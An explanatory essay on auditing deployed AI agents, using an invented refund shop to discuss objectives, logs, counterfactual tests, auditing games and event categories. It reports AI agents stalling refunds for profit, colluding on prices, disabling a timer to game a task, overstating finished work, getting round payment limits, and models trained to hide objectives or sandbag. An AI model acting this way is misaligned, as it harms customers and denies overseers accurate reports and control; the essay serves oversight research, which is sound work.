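# Auditing AI agents after deployment: objectives, logs, counterfactual tests and the comparison with financial audit

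## What it means to audit an AI agent that is already in use

An audit of a deployed AI agent examines evidence of what the agent has done in real use, judges it against stated criteria, and reports a conclusion. The auditor must be someone other than the party examined. An agent here is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools that change something outside it, such as by sending an email, paying an invoice or deleting a file. The practice takes its name from financial audit. It is young, and researchers and standards bodies do not agree on what counts as an audit. Companies already let agents act on systems that affect real customers, and a good test result before release does not establish how an agent behaves there.

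### A refund that nobody can judge by its outcome

An invented online shop sells household goods and uses an AI agent to handle refunds. (All figures about the shop are also invented.) The agent can read order records and the carrier's delivery scans, write to customers, ask them for photographs, pay refunds of up to $150, offer store credit, refuse a claim, or pass the case to staff. Under the shop's policy, customers who prove within 30 days of delivery that goods arrived damaged get their money back.

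A run is one episode of the agent's work, from the task it receives to its last action. The shop stores a log of each run, with the inputs (the customer's messages and the instructions in force that day), the tool calls and their results, and, if the shop chooses to keep it, the model's written reasoning. A monitor, which is a program and usually another model, reads the runs and flags suspicious ones.

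A customer writes 27 days after delivery that her $64 lamp came with a cracked base, and she attaches a photograph. The agent thanks her and asks for a sharper one. She sends it on day 31, and the agent refuses the claim because the proof came too late. She complains that the agent deliberately stalled her.

The agent refused the claim and cited the right clause of the policy, but there are several possible explanations for the refusal. The first photograph may really have been too dark to show anything, or it may have been fine and the agent misread it. The agent may also tend to favour paying out less, whatever the merits of a claim, and making one more request in the last days of the window is an easy way to do that. In the first case the shop would do nothing, in the second it would fix how the agent reads images, and in the third it would take the agent off refunds altogether. The log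 helps because it includes the photograph, but a photograph of borderline quality would not settle whether the agent misread it, and no single run can show a tendency to pay out less. The monitor may well have passed the run, because every step the agent took was allowed.

Something like this has already happened in simulation. Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, has models manage competing vending businesses in Vending-Bench Arena. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 gave customers $8.54 in refunds over six runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still won. In one run, Opus 5 wrote that leaving refund emails unanswered used no money or tokens (the units of text a model processes) and carried no obvious penalty. Without that written reasoning, the unanswered emails would have looked much like a backlog.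 Inc. reported that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, offered a customer a $3.50 refund and then reconsidered. These were contests for profit in a simulated market, so they don't show how often a real shop's agent would do the same.

### Evaluation, monitoring, audit and investigation

Four activities could touch the lamp case, and people mix them up because they draw on much the same evidence.

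| Activity | Who does it | Against what | With what result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation before release | The developer, or testers it invites | Test tasks with pass marks | Scores, and a decision to release or hold back |
| Monitoring | The company that runs the agent, mostly by program | Thresholds and descriptions of suspect behaviour, which the company can change at will | Flags, alerts and trend lines |
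| Audit | Someone other than the party examined | Stated criteria | A reported conclusion for people who rely on it |
| Investigation after an incident | The operator, the developer or an outside body | The question of what happened and why | An account of causes and responsibility |

Before release, the developer might have tested the agent on several hundred invented claims, some with dark photographs, and counted the correct decisions. Monitoring would track the refusal rate each week and raise an alert if it jumped. An auditor would start from a criterion, such as that the agent asks for more proof only when the first proof is unreadable, then sample runs that contain a second request and report how many violate the criterion. An investigator would start from the lamp claim and work backwards to find out why the agent handled it as it did.

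The literature uses "audit" more loosely than the table does. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026), which is motivated partly by the EU AI Act's checks on high-risk systems, uses "AI auditing" for measuring how well an agent would perform under its intended conditions of use. That definition includes neither an examiner nor an examined party, and the activity it describes is an evaluation. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes something closer to an investigation. In its example, an agent emails a customer on someone's behalf, and the next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. The auditor has to reconstruct what happened, check it against policy and assign responsibility. The paper also adds a useful third verdict to "complied" and "violated", which is "undecidable from the record". If the shop's log omits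 the customer's first photograph, nobody can decide whether the second request was justified, however many other events the log contains.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes ongoing oversight, which checks whether the system is behaving within approved bounds, from retrospective investigation, which follows an alleged harm and examines what the system was and what had changed. But someone has to notice an incident before it can be investigated. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) defines an incident as a publicly documented event in which an agent, acting through tools, produced or attempted an effect outside the scope its operator sanctioned. The shop's agent is allowed to ask for photographs and refuse late claims, so the lamp case is not an incident by that definition. If the agent does lean towards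 refusing, it could refuse a thousand claims without any of them counting as an incident.

An audit's criteria matter as much as its evidence. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly marked Black defendants as high risk more often than other defendants. The developer answered that its scores were calibrated, meaning that people with the same score reoffended at the same rate in each group. Both sides used defensible definitions of fairness but reached opposite conclusions from the same data. An auditor who reads the shop's runs without first defining what counts as an unjustified request for proof is likely to end up in the same kind of dispute.

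### Staff who read the flagged runs

When a developer's own staff read the runs flagged by a monitor each week, they are monitoring the agent rather than auditing it, because the company is examining itself. The same is true of more thorough checks. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes a network of the company's own vending machines, small enough for staff to check almost every customer interaction by hand for behavior ranging from power-seeking and deception to scamming customers. This is still monitoring, even though staff read the interactions carefully and the company published an account of the work.

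Standards bodies define audits more broadly and include those that an organisation conducts on itself. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) classes internal audits as first-party audits, alongside second-party audits, in which an organisation examines its supplier, and third-party audits, such as certification. *Audit*, a glossary entry by ERA, the EU's railway agency, reproduces another ISO definition, which describes an audit as a "systematic and independent process" for judging evidence against criteria and allows an organisation to audit itself. Vadlamani and colleagues also list internal teams among the auditors. Within one company, "independent" can only mean something like that the audit team did not build the agent and does not answer to the people who did.

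The stricter sense matters because of the people who have to rely on the audit's conclusion. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. They also concede that a company's own statements benefit from inside access, while outside assessors are often free of conflicts of interest but see too little to assess the risk. They therefore propose third-party audits with deep access to non-public information. The proposal covers the developers of the most capable models but not companies that only deploy them, like the refund shop. They add that an audit of such a company would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model.

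Reading only flagged runs also limits the evidence to what the monitor picked out, and making the reader independent would not fix this. The monitor did not flag the lamp run, so it was not included in the weekly reading. Staff who have read a hundred flagged runs know only about those hundred. To turn the weekly reading into an audit, the shop would have to give the job to someone else, include runs that the monitor passed, write the criteria down first, and have the reader report a conclusion.

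### Why a test before release leaves the question open

Brundage and colleagues recount that pre-release tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart found safety problems that developers then fixed before the models came out. But a test covers only the situations its designers thought of, and few designers would have thought of the one in Mitchell (2026), *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer*. The toilet-paper company Who Gives A Crap emailed a customer that a subscription would go from $66 for 48 rolls to $69.50 for 24. The 24 was a typo for 48. When the customer asked the company's AI agent about the increase, the agent confirmed it, and the company suspended the agent.

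The agent being audited can also change. The shop may add a tool that pays out store credit, or add a line about refund costs to the agent's instructions. The vendor may replace the underlying model. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* notes that upstream providers may continue to patch, retrain and change dependencies for as long as a system is in use. Even an agent that nobody has changed can behave unexpectedly. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out that the same input can produce subtly or vastly different behaviour on different occasions. They also report that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they act differently in use.

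Long runs make these problems worse. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent has a 1% chance of error at each step, independent of the other steps. It would complete a 10-step test without error about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90), but a 200-step job only about 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). Real errors are not independent. An agent may notice a mistake and repair it, or it may build on the mistake and end up in a situation that no test contained. Tests can also miss problems that appear only after time has passed. A test that supplies the second photograph of the lamp straight away never reaches day 31, when the problem in the complaint arose.

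Agents in use also interact with other agents. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes an Andon Labs simulation in which three models ran competing vending machines for a simulated year and could email one another under pseudonyms. They began to coordinate prices once they learned that their machines would share a busy street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Testing any one of the models alone could not have revealed this collusion.

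The same forces can make an audit out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion that was accurate when it was reached may mislead within days or weeks. They want each finding to state its assumptions and to expire when one of them fails. For the refund agent, a conclusion would apply only to one model version, one set of tools and one set of instructions, and auditors would review it whenever any of these changed.

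### What NIST heard from practitioners

NIST's report AI 800-4, published in March 2026, is the broadest survey so far of how people monitor AI systems after release. Staff at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation began in April 2025 with 23 papers and a draft list of categories, compiled partly with the help of three language models. They then held three workshops: one for 33 experts from federal agencies, one for 26 from universities, civil society and industry, and one for 157 attendees, who had to propose their own categories before seeing the draft. These figures add up to 216, although the report also gives a total of over 250. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme, and the reading list grew to 87 papers.

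Nobody recorded the workshops, so the quotations come from notes. The method shows what practitioners find hard, but it does not measure how often deployed systems go wrong. The literature it covers also stops in June 2025, before the release of any model named above.

| NIST category | NIST's question, shortened | What it might cover at the refund shop |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of claims that the agent decides correctly |
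| Operational | Is service consistent across the infrastructure? | Outages of the order database, gaps in the logs |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and of high quality? | Whether customers understand a refusal |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Forged photographs, instructions hidden in a message |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to regulations and directives? | Consumer law, the shop's own refund policy |
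| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether some groups of customers fare worse across many shops |

Many of the difficulties affect more than one category. Practitioners lack trusted standards for methods and tools; one attendee said that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". They see too little of the models and of what other companies' applications do with their data. Products change faster than human reviewers can follow, competitive pressure discourages oversight, and qualified staff are scarce. Other problems are specific to one category. Functionality monitoring lacks ground truth, which at the shop would be a set of claims whose right answers are known. Without it, the shop cannot say what share of refusals is wrong. In operational monitoring, logs are scattered across separate systems.

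Attendees also asked, "What is the difference between monitoring and an audit?" NIST's own summary, *New Report*, lists the relationship between the two as an open question. Another attendee asked how anyone can trust internal compliance monitoring when there are so many compliance failures. The stricter definition of audit is one answer to both questions.

None of the six categories would reliably catch an agent with the wrong objective, meaning one whose choices tend, across changed circumstances, towards an outcome other than the task it was set. Functionality is the nearest, but a check on whether the system works as intended usually compares outputs with expected outputs, and the refused lamp claim would pass because it cites the correct clause. Compliance monitoring would catch the agent only if it broke a rule. Rao and colleagues put deception and scheming, in which a model appears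 cooperative while it works towards other ends, under security, and they list the detection of deceptive behaviour as a barrier in that category. But the shop's agent can pursue the wrong objective without deceiving anyone, for example by openly asking for another photograph.

The report gives its one direct example of a hidden objective in its discussion of poor visibility into models, which is outside the six categories. Several teams tried to find a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the model's training data, and the team without that access failed. The shop would also lack that access because it rents its model from a vendor.

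So the scheme has no category for a wrong objective. Vadlamani and colleagues turn its six categories into six types of audit, which leaves the same gap. Brundage and colleagues, however, list harm from an AI system "pursuing the wrong goal" among the risks an audit should cover. An auditor of the refund agent would have to add the wrong objective to the criteria separately and say beforehand what behaviour would count as evidence of it.

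## Whether an agent's behaviour can show what it is aiming at

Before an auditor can look for a wrong objective in the refund agent, someone has to define "objective". People use the word for at least four things, all present in the lamp case. The shop instructed the agent to apply its refund policy. The vendor trained the underlying model towards a target that the shop may not know, perhaps high customer ratings. The agent told the customer it was requesting a second photograph because the first was not sharp enough. And across many claims, the agent's choices may tend towards an outcome that nobody asked for, such as a short queue.

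An audit for a wrong objective examines what an agent tends to do when the facts change. In practice, the agent's objective is the goal that best predicts this behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) take a similar view in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. An auditor can therefore use the word "objective" without deciding whether the agent wants anything.

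The instruction, the training target and the stated reason are all evidence about the objective, but each can differ from it. A model may learn to pursue something that was merely correlated with the training target. A stated reason can also be false. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained a model to steer conversations towards emotional attachment and not to disclose this when asked.

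### Two goals and one log

Suppose that the refund agent closes 400 claims in a hypothetical week. In 310 of them, the customer sends a clear photograph in good time and the agent pays. In 80, no proof arrives within 30 days and the agent refuses. In the other ten, as in the lamp case, the customer sends a borderline photograph in the last days of the window, and the agent asks for a better one and then refuses the claim.

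An agent that aims to apply the policy would do all this, provided the ten photographs really were too poor. So would an agent that aims to close tickets quickly. Paying is the fastest way to close a clear claim, because a refusal would bring a complaint, and refusing is the fastest way to close a late claim that has no proof. Asking for another picture when a photograph is borderline takes the ticket out of the queue at once, because the shop's ticket system stops timing a case while it is waiting for the customer. The two agents would make the same tool calls and leave the same log.

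An auditor can tell the two goals apart only from a case in which speed and policy require different actions. Ten times as many claims of the same kinds would not help, so the auditor may have to construct such a case with a paired test.

### Why more observation does not settle it

The refund example is one instance of a general argument:

1. An auditor who relies on behaviour sees which action the agent takes in each situation, and at the very best sees this for every situation.
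2. A goal produces actions only in combination with some ability to pursue it.
3. Even if the agent pursues its goal perfectly, more than one goal would produce the same actions.
4. If nobody knows how well the agent pursues its goal, any goal at all fits its actions, given a suitable account of its ability.
5. Preferring the simplest combination of goal and ability does not pick out the right one.

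If all five hold, behaviour alone cannot determine the objective. Few people would dispute the first two. The other three come from work on inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring a reward function (a goal written as a number for each step) from observed behaviour.

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) assumes that the observed behaviour is optimal and characterises all the reward functions for which that is true. There is always more than one such function, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every behaviour optimal.

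Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which reward functions remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data. One way to change a reward function without changing the best behaviour is to add a term that cancels itself out:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s and s′ are the situations before and after action a, Φ gives every situation a number, and γ discounts later rewards. Suppose R₁ gives the refund agent a point for each correct decision, and R₂ also adds five points when a case enters the state "photograph received" and subtracts five when it leaves. Every case leaves that state before it closes, so the extra points cancel (discounting aside). The agent makes the same choices under R₁ and R₂, so an auditor can't tell from any log whether it values photographs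 for their own sake, and doesn't need to know.

A more serious ambiguity is that two reward functions can fit the same behaviour but predict different behaviour once conditions change. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that half the customers whom the agent asks for another photograph give up. One reward function gives zero points whether they reply or give up. Another gives 10 points when a customer gives up and deducts 10 when she replies. Both average zero, so the agent's behaviour doesn't show which one it has. Then the shop switches to a tedious upload form, and 90% give up. Under the second reward function, a request is now worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 points, and the agent would start asking everybody. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when an action's consequences change, a reward function that fitted the old behaviour perfectly may assign that action any value.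 They add that a result this strong depends on letting the reward vary with how an action turns out.

An agent that always acts optimally reveals less about how strongly it prefers one outcome to another than an agent that sometimes makes mistakes. If an agent makes mistakes less often when they would be worse for its aims, an observer can infer the strength of its preferences from how often it makes each mistake.

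Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that the agent is good at pursuing its goal. They describe the agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour, including any biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour, because a planner can be defined to produce the same behaviour whatever the reward function is. They wrote about inferring human preferences, but the proof doesn't depend on the agent being human. The refusal of the lamp claim is equally consistent with an agent that aims to apply the policy but reads photographs badly and one that reads them perfectly but aims to pay out less.

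Preferring the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour is not enough to identify its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward function. Any such pair must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a bare description of the behaviour. Some empty explanations are almost that short, such as a planner that ignores its reward function, combined with a reward of zero. Explanations that people would find reasonable, with real goals and particular biases, are longer. Each reasonable explanation also has a counterpart in which the agent has the opposite goal and always picks the worst action for it. The counterpart is about the same length because it adds only two minus signs.

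This part of the argument is not a strict proof, because program length depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language that favours the reasonable explanation. In practice, though, it is hard to avoid the conclusion that an observer can infer a goal from behaviour only by assuming which goals and failings are plausible, and that these assumptions cannot come from the behaviour itself.

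### What an auditor can do without the one true goal

An auditor can still do useful work despite this ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity does no harm if every reward function that fits the data gives the same answer in the application at hand. Here, the auditor usually needs to predict the agent's behaviour. For example, an auditor might state that, with this model version and these tools, the agent asks for a second photograph only when the first is unreadable. This statement covers a stated range of situations and is true or false regardless of the agent's goal. The auditor can ignore the mirror-image explanation because it predicts the same refusals as the reasonable one.

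Being able to predict the refusals would not be enough for the shop to remedy them, though, because two explanations can fit everything the agent does now but imply different behaviour after a change. If the agent misreads photographs, a model that reads images better will refuse fewer valid claims. If the agent is inclined to pay out less, the same upgrade may only make it better at finding grounds for refusal.

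Interventions close part of this gap. The auditor could ask the agent to describe the damage in the same photographs in a task where no refund depends on the answer. If it describes the damage correctly there but calls the photographs unreadable in refund claims, poor image reading is a bad explanation. This inference assumes that the agent reads images equally well in both tasks. Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer has to bring in assumptions of this kind about ability, but this one is modest and the auditor can state it openly.

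### Agents as systems that adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent in terms of interventions, as a system that would behave differently if its actions affected the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is well suited to reducing the flow, but it is not an agent under this definition because it would not adjust if someone widened the pipe.

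In a small example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. The experimenter then lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1 and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials. If the mouse switches to going left, the cheese was a reason for its choice. If it keeps going right, it may just have a habit of going right.

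At the shop, an auditor could have staff reopen every refused claim, so that a refusal no longer closes the ticket, and tell the agent about the change. If the agent then refuses fewer borderline claims, closing tickets was part of what drove its choices. If it refuses as many as before, the result is harder to interpret, because the agent may not have taken in the change.

The definition is narrower than the everyday sense of an AI agent as a model that calls tools. A thermostat is not an agent by itself, because it would keep working the same way if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, although its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues apply similar reasoning to most systems trained by trial and error. These systems stop adapting when training ends, so only the system together with its training process counts as an agent. A language model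 may adapt within a single run if its instructions describe a change, but an auditor would have to check that it does.

### A measure of goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues ask how strongly a system's behaviour points to a given goal. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It takes a candidate goal U and works out how systems at every level of competence would choose if they pursued U and were otherwise as random as possible. It then compares the best of these predictions with a blind guess. For a sequence of decisions, the measure is

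MEG(U) = max over β of E[ Σₜ ( log p_β(aₜ | sₜ) − log(1/nₜ) ) ]

where aₜ is the action in situation sₜ, nₜ is the number of available actions, and p_β is the probability of that action for a system that pursues U with competence β. E is the average over what the system actually does.

A simpler mouse sees where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives the cheese side a probability of 0.8, so the average logarithm of the probability given to the mouse's actual move is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50. A blind guess between two squares scores ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness towards the cheese is 0.19, the difference between these scores. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a goal-directedness of 0.69, the maximum, and one that moves at random has zero. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets 0.69, because β can be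 negative. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such cases a minus sign.

The same arithmetic works for the refund agent. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that half the cases with borderline photographs fall near the deadline, and that the agent asks for another picture in 80% of those cases and 20% of the others, whether or not the picture it has is readable. The goal of letting the window lapse scores 0.19, and the goal of getting readable proof scores zero if readability is unrelated to the date. If the unreadable photographs were exactly the late ones, both goals would score 0.19 and the measure could not distinguish them.

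An auditor could not make this calculation from a year of logs alone, because it requires trying out different behaviours in the environment, or at least knowing what each would have led to. The score also depends on which outcomes the auditor includes, and it can be misleadingly low if the agent is aiming at something nobody measured. If the outcomes are the agent's own actions, any system that always acts the same way in the same situation looks perfectly directed towards them, so measuring a language model against the text it produces would reveal little.

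MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure only in a grid of 40 squares with a cliff along one edge. Scores fell as behaviour became more random and when the experimenters enlarged the target area. More kinds of behaviour reach a larger target, so reaching it is weaker evidence of aiming. Likewise, if nearly any way of handling the shop's claims would keep refund costs low, low costs are weak evidence that the agent is aiming for them.

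### Experiments with planted objectives

This theory does not show how often auditors find a hidden objective in practice. Researchers study that with auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have an objective and hide it, and other teams try to discover it. The best-known example is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), by Marks and colleagues. They gave a model the objective of reward hacking, which means seeking high scores in training in ways its designers did not intend, and then trained it to conceal that objective. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found the objective. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, by Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), the successful teams had access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its training data, while the team that could only send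 the model queries failed.

The game involved one model and four teams, so we can't tell how much the weights, the training data and the teams' skill each contributed to the results. NIST's example of a hidden objective, in which the training data was decisive, appears to come from the same game.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) replaced them with AI investigators that start afresh each time. A single investigator solved the game in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. When many investigators worked in parallel and another process pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Tools for inspecting the model's internals and for searching its training data were key to solving the game. Anthropic had used this game to develop the investigators,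 so the rates may overstate their ability.

AuditBench used 56 models instead of one. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a bias towards Russia's geopolitical interests, into four models, varying how they instilled the behaviour and how they trained the model to hide it. An AI investigator examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses and succeeded if one was right, a more generous standard than most audits could use.

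| What the investigator had | What the extra tool does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | None | 35.5% |
| Text completion | Makes the model continue raw text outside a conversation | 58.0% |
| User sampling | Makes the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | Fixes the opening words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | Alters the model's internal activity in a direction linked to honest answers | 22.3% |

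The three successful tools do not look inside the model. They worked this well only when an auxiliary model generated a varied set of prompts. Without that help, the investigator did no better with them than with chat. User sampling exposed a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, a behaviour that would not have shown up in logs of conversations with anyone else. When the model was made to write the user's part, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the investigator followed that up.

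How the researchers had trained a model mattered as much as the tools did. On the hardest versions, which had learned from demonstrations of the behaviour and received the stronger training in concealment, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. In an easier test, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) found that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to hide it, and wrongly flagged neither of two harmless models.

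### Access to internals and training data

MacDermott and colleagues give a theoretical reason to examine a network's internals. If researchers could work out the procedure a network has learned, they might see which outcomes it is directed towards, including ones that no test measured, and the answer might still hold when conditions change. In 2024 MacDermott and colleagues judged that such methods were in their infancy, but evidence for them has since grown. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access, which shows only inputs and outputs, was not enough to identify the models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) that deliberately underperform in tests. That paper warns against reading too much into its results, since it had only ten models and a single team of auditors.

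*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a search for patterns of internal activity that were stronger in text showing a planted objective than in control text. For one objective, promoting a brand, the patterns pointed directly to the brand's mousse cakes. Suppressing them reduced the planted behaviour from 100% to zero and left the controls unchanged. This is strong evidence that the patterns helped to cause the behaviour, because the researchers intervened on them and did not just observe them. However, the search started from text that already showed the objective, which an auditor who does not know what to look for would not have.

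AuditBench provides the main evidence on the other side. Tools for inspecting a model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but did slightly worse than plain chat on those with the stronger concealment training. Some failures were the investigator's. In a model that cheats on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code, one tool found features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator still asked general questions about puzzles. A better investigator might get more out of the same tools. Sheshadri and colleagues note that planted behaviours may be easier to find in a model's internals than objectives that emerge in ordinary training.

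The value of access to a model may also depend on the question. Goyal and colleagues trained small networks as auditors and varied their size, the number of queries they could make and how much of the model they could see. More queries and larger auditors mattered more than access for estimating unfairness between two groups. Access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had swapped in a false response. The first level of access to the model's internals brought most of the benefit for detecting lies by language models, and deeper access did not always help with kinds of lie the auditor had not trained on. None of these tasks involved searching for an unknown objective, and the auditors learned from examples with known answers.

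The experiments show that auditors without access to internals or training data can miss an objective that someone has deliberately hidden, but they do not show that such access is always necessary. Training data can show what the developer trained a model towards, but the model may have learned something else. Most of the experiments also involved conversations with models rather than long runs in which an agent acts through tools.

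The shop's auditor probably won't get the refund agent's weights or training data, but can still test, across a stated range of claims, whether the agent favours refusals or short queues, because someone can write down those suspicions in advance. The audit could miss an objective that nobody has thought of and that appears only with customers who are in neither the logs nor the tests.

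## What an ongoing audit counts

An auditor counts the events in an agent's log that a wrong objective makes likely, because the objective itself cannot be counted. Each kind of event needs a definition precise enough that two people labeling the same run separately would agree. Six kinds recur in research on agents and in companies' own monitoring. The cases in the table come from the invented refund shop.

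| Event | Definition | Clear case | Hard case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting outside granted scope | A tool call uses data, a tool, a purpose or a time that the agent's instructions rule out | The agent reads the order history of a customer who has made no claim | It reads a claimant's earlier claims to check for fraud, and the instructions don't mention earlier claims |
| Reporting work falsely | The agent makes a statement about its own work that the log contradicts | It tells a customer that it has paid her refund, and the log contains no payment | It says it "checked the photograph", and the log shows only that it opened the file |
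| Gaming the measure of success | An action improves the agent's score without helping what the score stands for | It marks an open claim as resolved to shorten the queue | It asks for another photograph, which stops the clock, when the first is borderline |
| Getting round a block | After a refusal or a limit, the agent reaches the same result by another route without asking anyone entitled to allow it | The system rejects a $180 refund, so the agent pays $150 and then $30 | The payment tool times out and the agent uses another, and the time-out may have been a fault or a limit |
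| Acquiring unneeded access | The agent obtains or keeps a permission or credential that no remaining step of its task requires | It creates a staff login for itself while handling one lamp claim | It obtains access to all delivery records because searching them one at a time is slow |
| Drifting from the instruction | The agent follows an instruction early in a run and later breaks it in a similar situation, while the instruction is still in force | In a backlog of 200 claims, it accepts clear photographs for the first 150 and then refuses equally clear ones | The later refusals concern more expensive goods, where more caution may be reasonable |

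One action can fit several definitions. Splitting the $180 refund bypasses a block and also exceeds the agent's scope, so the auditor records both labels but counts one action. If the log lacks the information needed to apply a definition, the reader marks the event as undecidable, and the auditor reports the number of undecidable events.

An agent may split a refund only because it misread the limit. But if nearly every block it gets around was keeping a ticket open, the auditor has reason to suspect that it does so to close tickets, and can test this.

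### Where readers disagree

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's scope into the data it may read, the tools it may use, the task it may pursue and how long it may continue. In the paper's example, someone asks an agent to draft a follow-up email, and it searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox for material. Each test task has a list of forbidden tool calls, so a program can detect violations by matching the agent's calls against the list.

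A company that deploys an agent rarely has such a list. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) notes that users seldom say which actions are off limits, so the agent has to infer its scope from context. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 real sessions, found agents treating a question about code as permission to change it. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that agents created test or draft files nobody had requested in up to 79% of runs on system tasks. Many programmers would not mind a leftover test script, so an auditor who counts every such file as overreach will report a high rate that is a poor measure of danger. When two readers disagree about such a case, the company should write down a rule for it, and the auditor should relabel the earlier runs accordingly.

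The number of false reports an audit counts depends on whether the record must contradict a claim or merely fail to support it. *AgentSWE* (2026), which had coding agents build other agents, counts a report as false only if the record contradicts it. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required reports, but the delivered file differed from every version the model had run. The record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) also counts claims that the record does not establish. Of the 339 such claims it analysed from real sessions, 69.3% overstated success.

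Neither result shows how common false reports are. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gives some evidence that one kind is rare. It offered 14 combinations of model and software a shortcut that would look like finished work. In 12 runs each, most of them never both took the shortcut and reported the job as done. But 12 runs is a small sample, and an agent that did this 20% of the time would still have about a 7% chance of not doing it in any of them (0.8¹² ≈ 0.07).

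Gaming the measure is easy to recognise when the agent tampers with the measurement. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes a case from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, in which a model was supposed to make a program run faster but disabled the timer instead. The lamp claim is harder because asking for another photograph can both follow the policy and improve the queue's recorded times. The auditor can ask whether the request would have been worth making if nobody timed the ticket. It would have been if the first photograph was unreadable, and two readers can judge that without guessing at the agent's motives.

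### Drift over a long run

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured drift in a simulated investment firm. They told a model to minimise the carbon emissions of its portfolio, or in other runs to maximise profit, and then sent it news and emails that favoured the opposite goal. Their score for drift through action is

GD = φ_b − φ_e

where φ_b is the share of the available budget that the agent puts into stocks matching its goal in a baseline run without pressure, and φ_e is the share in the test run. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. A negative difference counts as zero.

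With a plain statement of the profit goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. An emphatic instruction to pursue only that goal reduced drift sharply. Another version gave the agent a temporary goal before requiring it to return to its main one. Here Arike and colleagues also scored drift through inaction, in which the agent kept stocks it should have sold. This was consistently larger than drift through action. At the shop, the equivalent would be an agent that still demands two photographs on Monday after staff told it to do so only until Friday. An auditor who looked only for new kinds of action would miss it.

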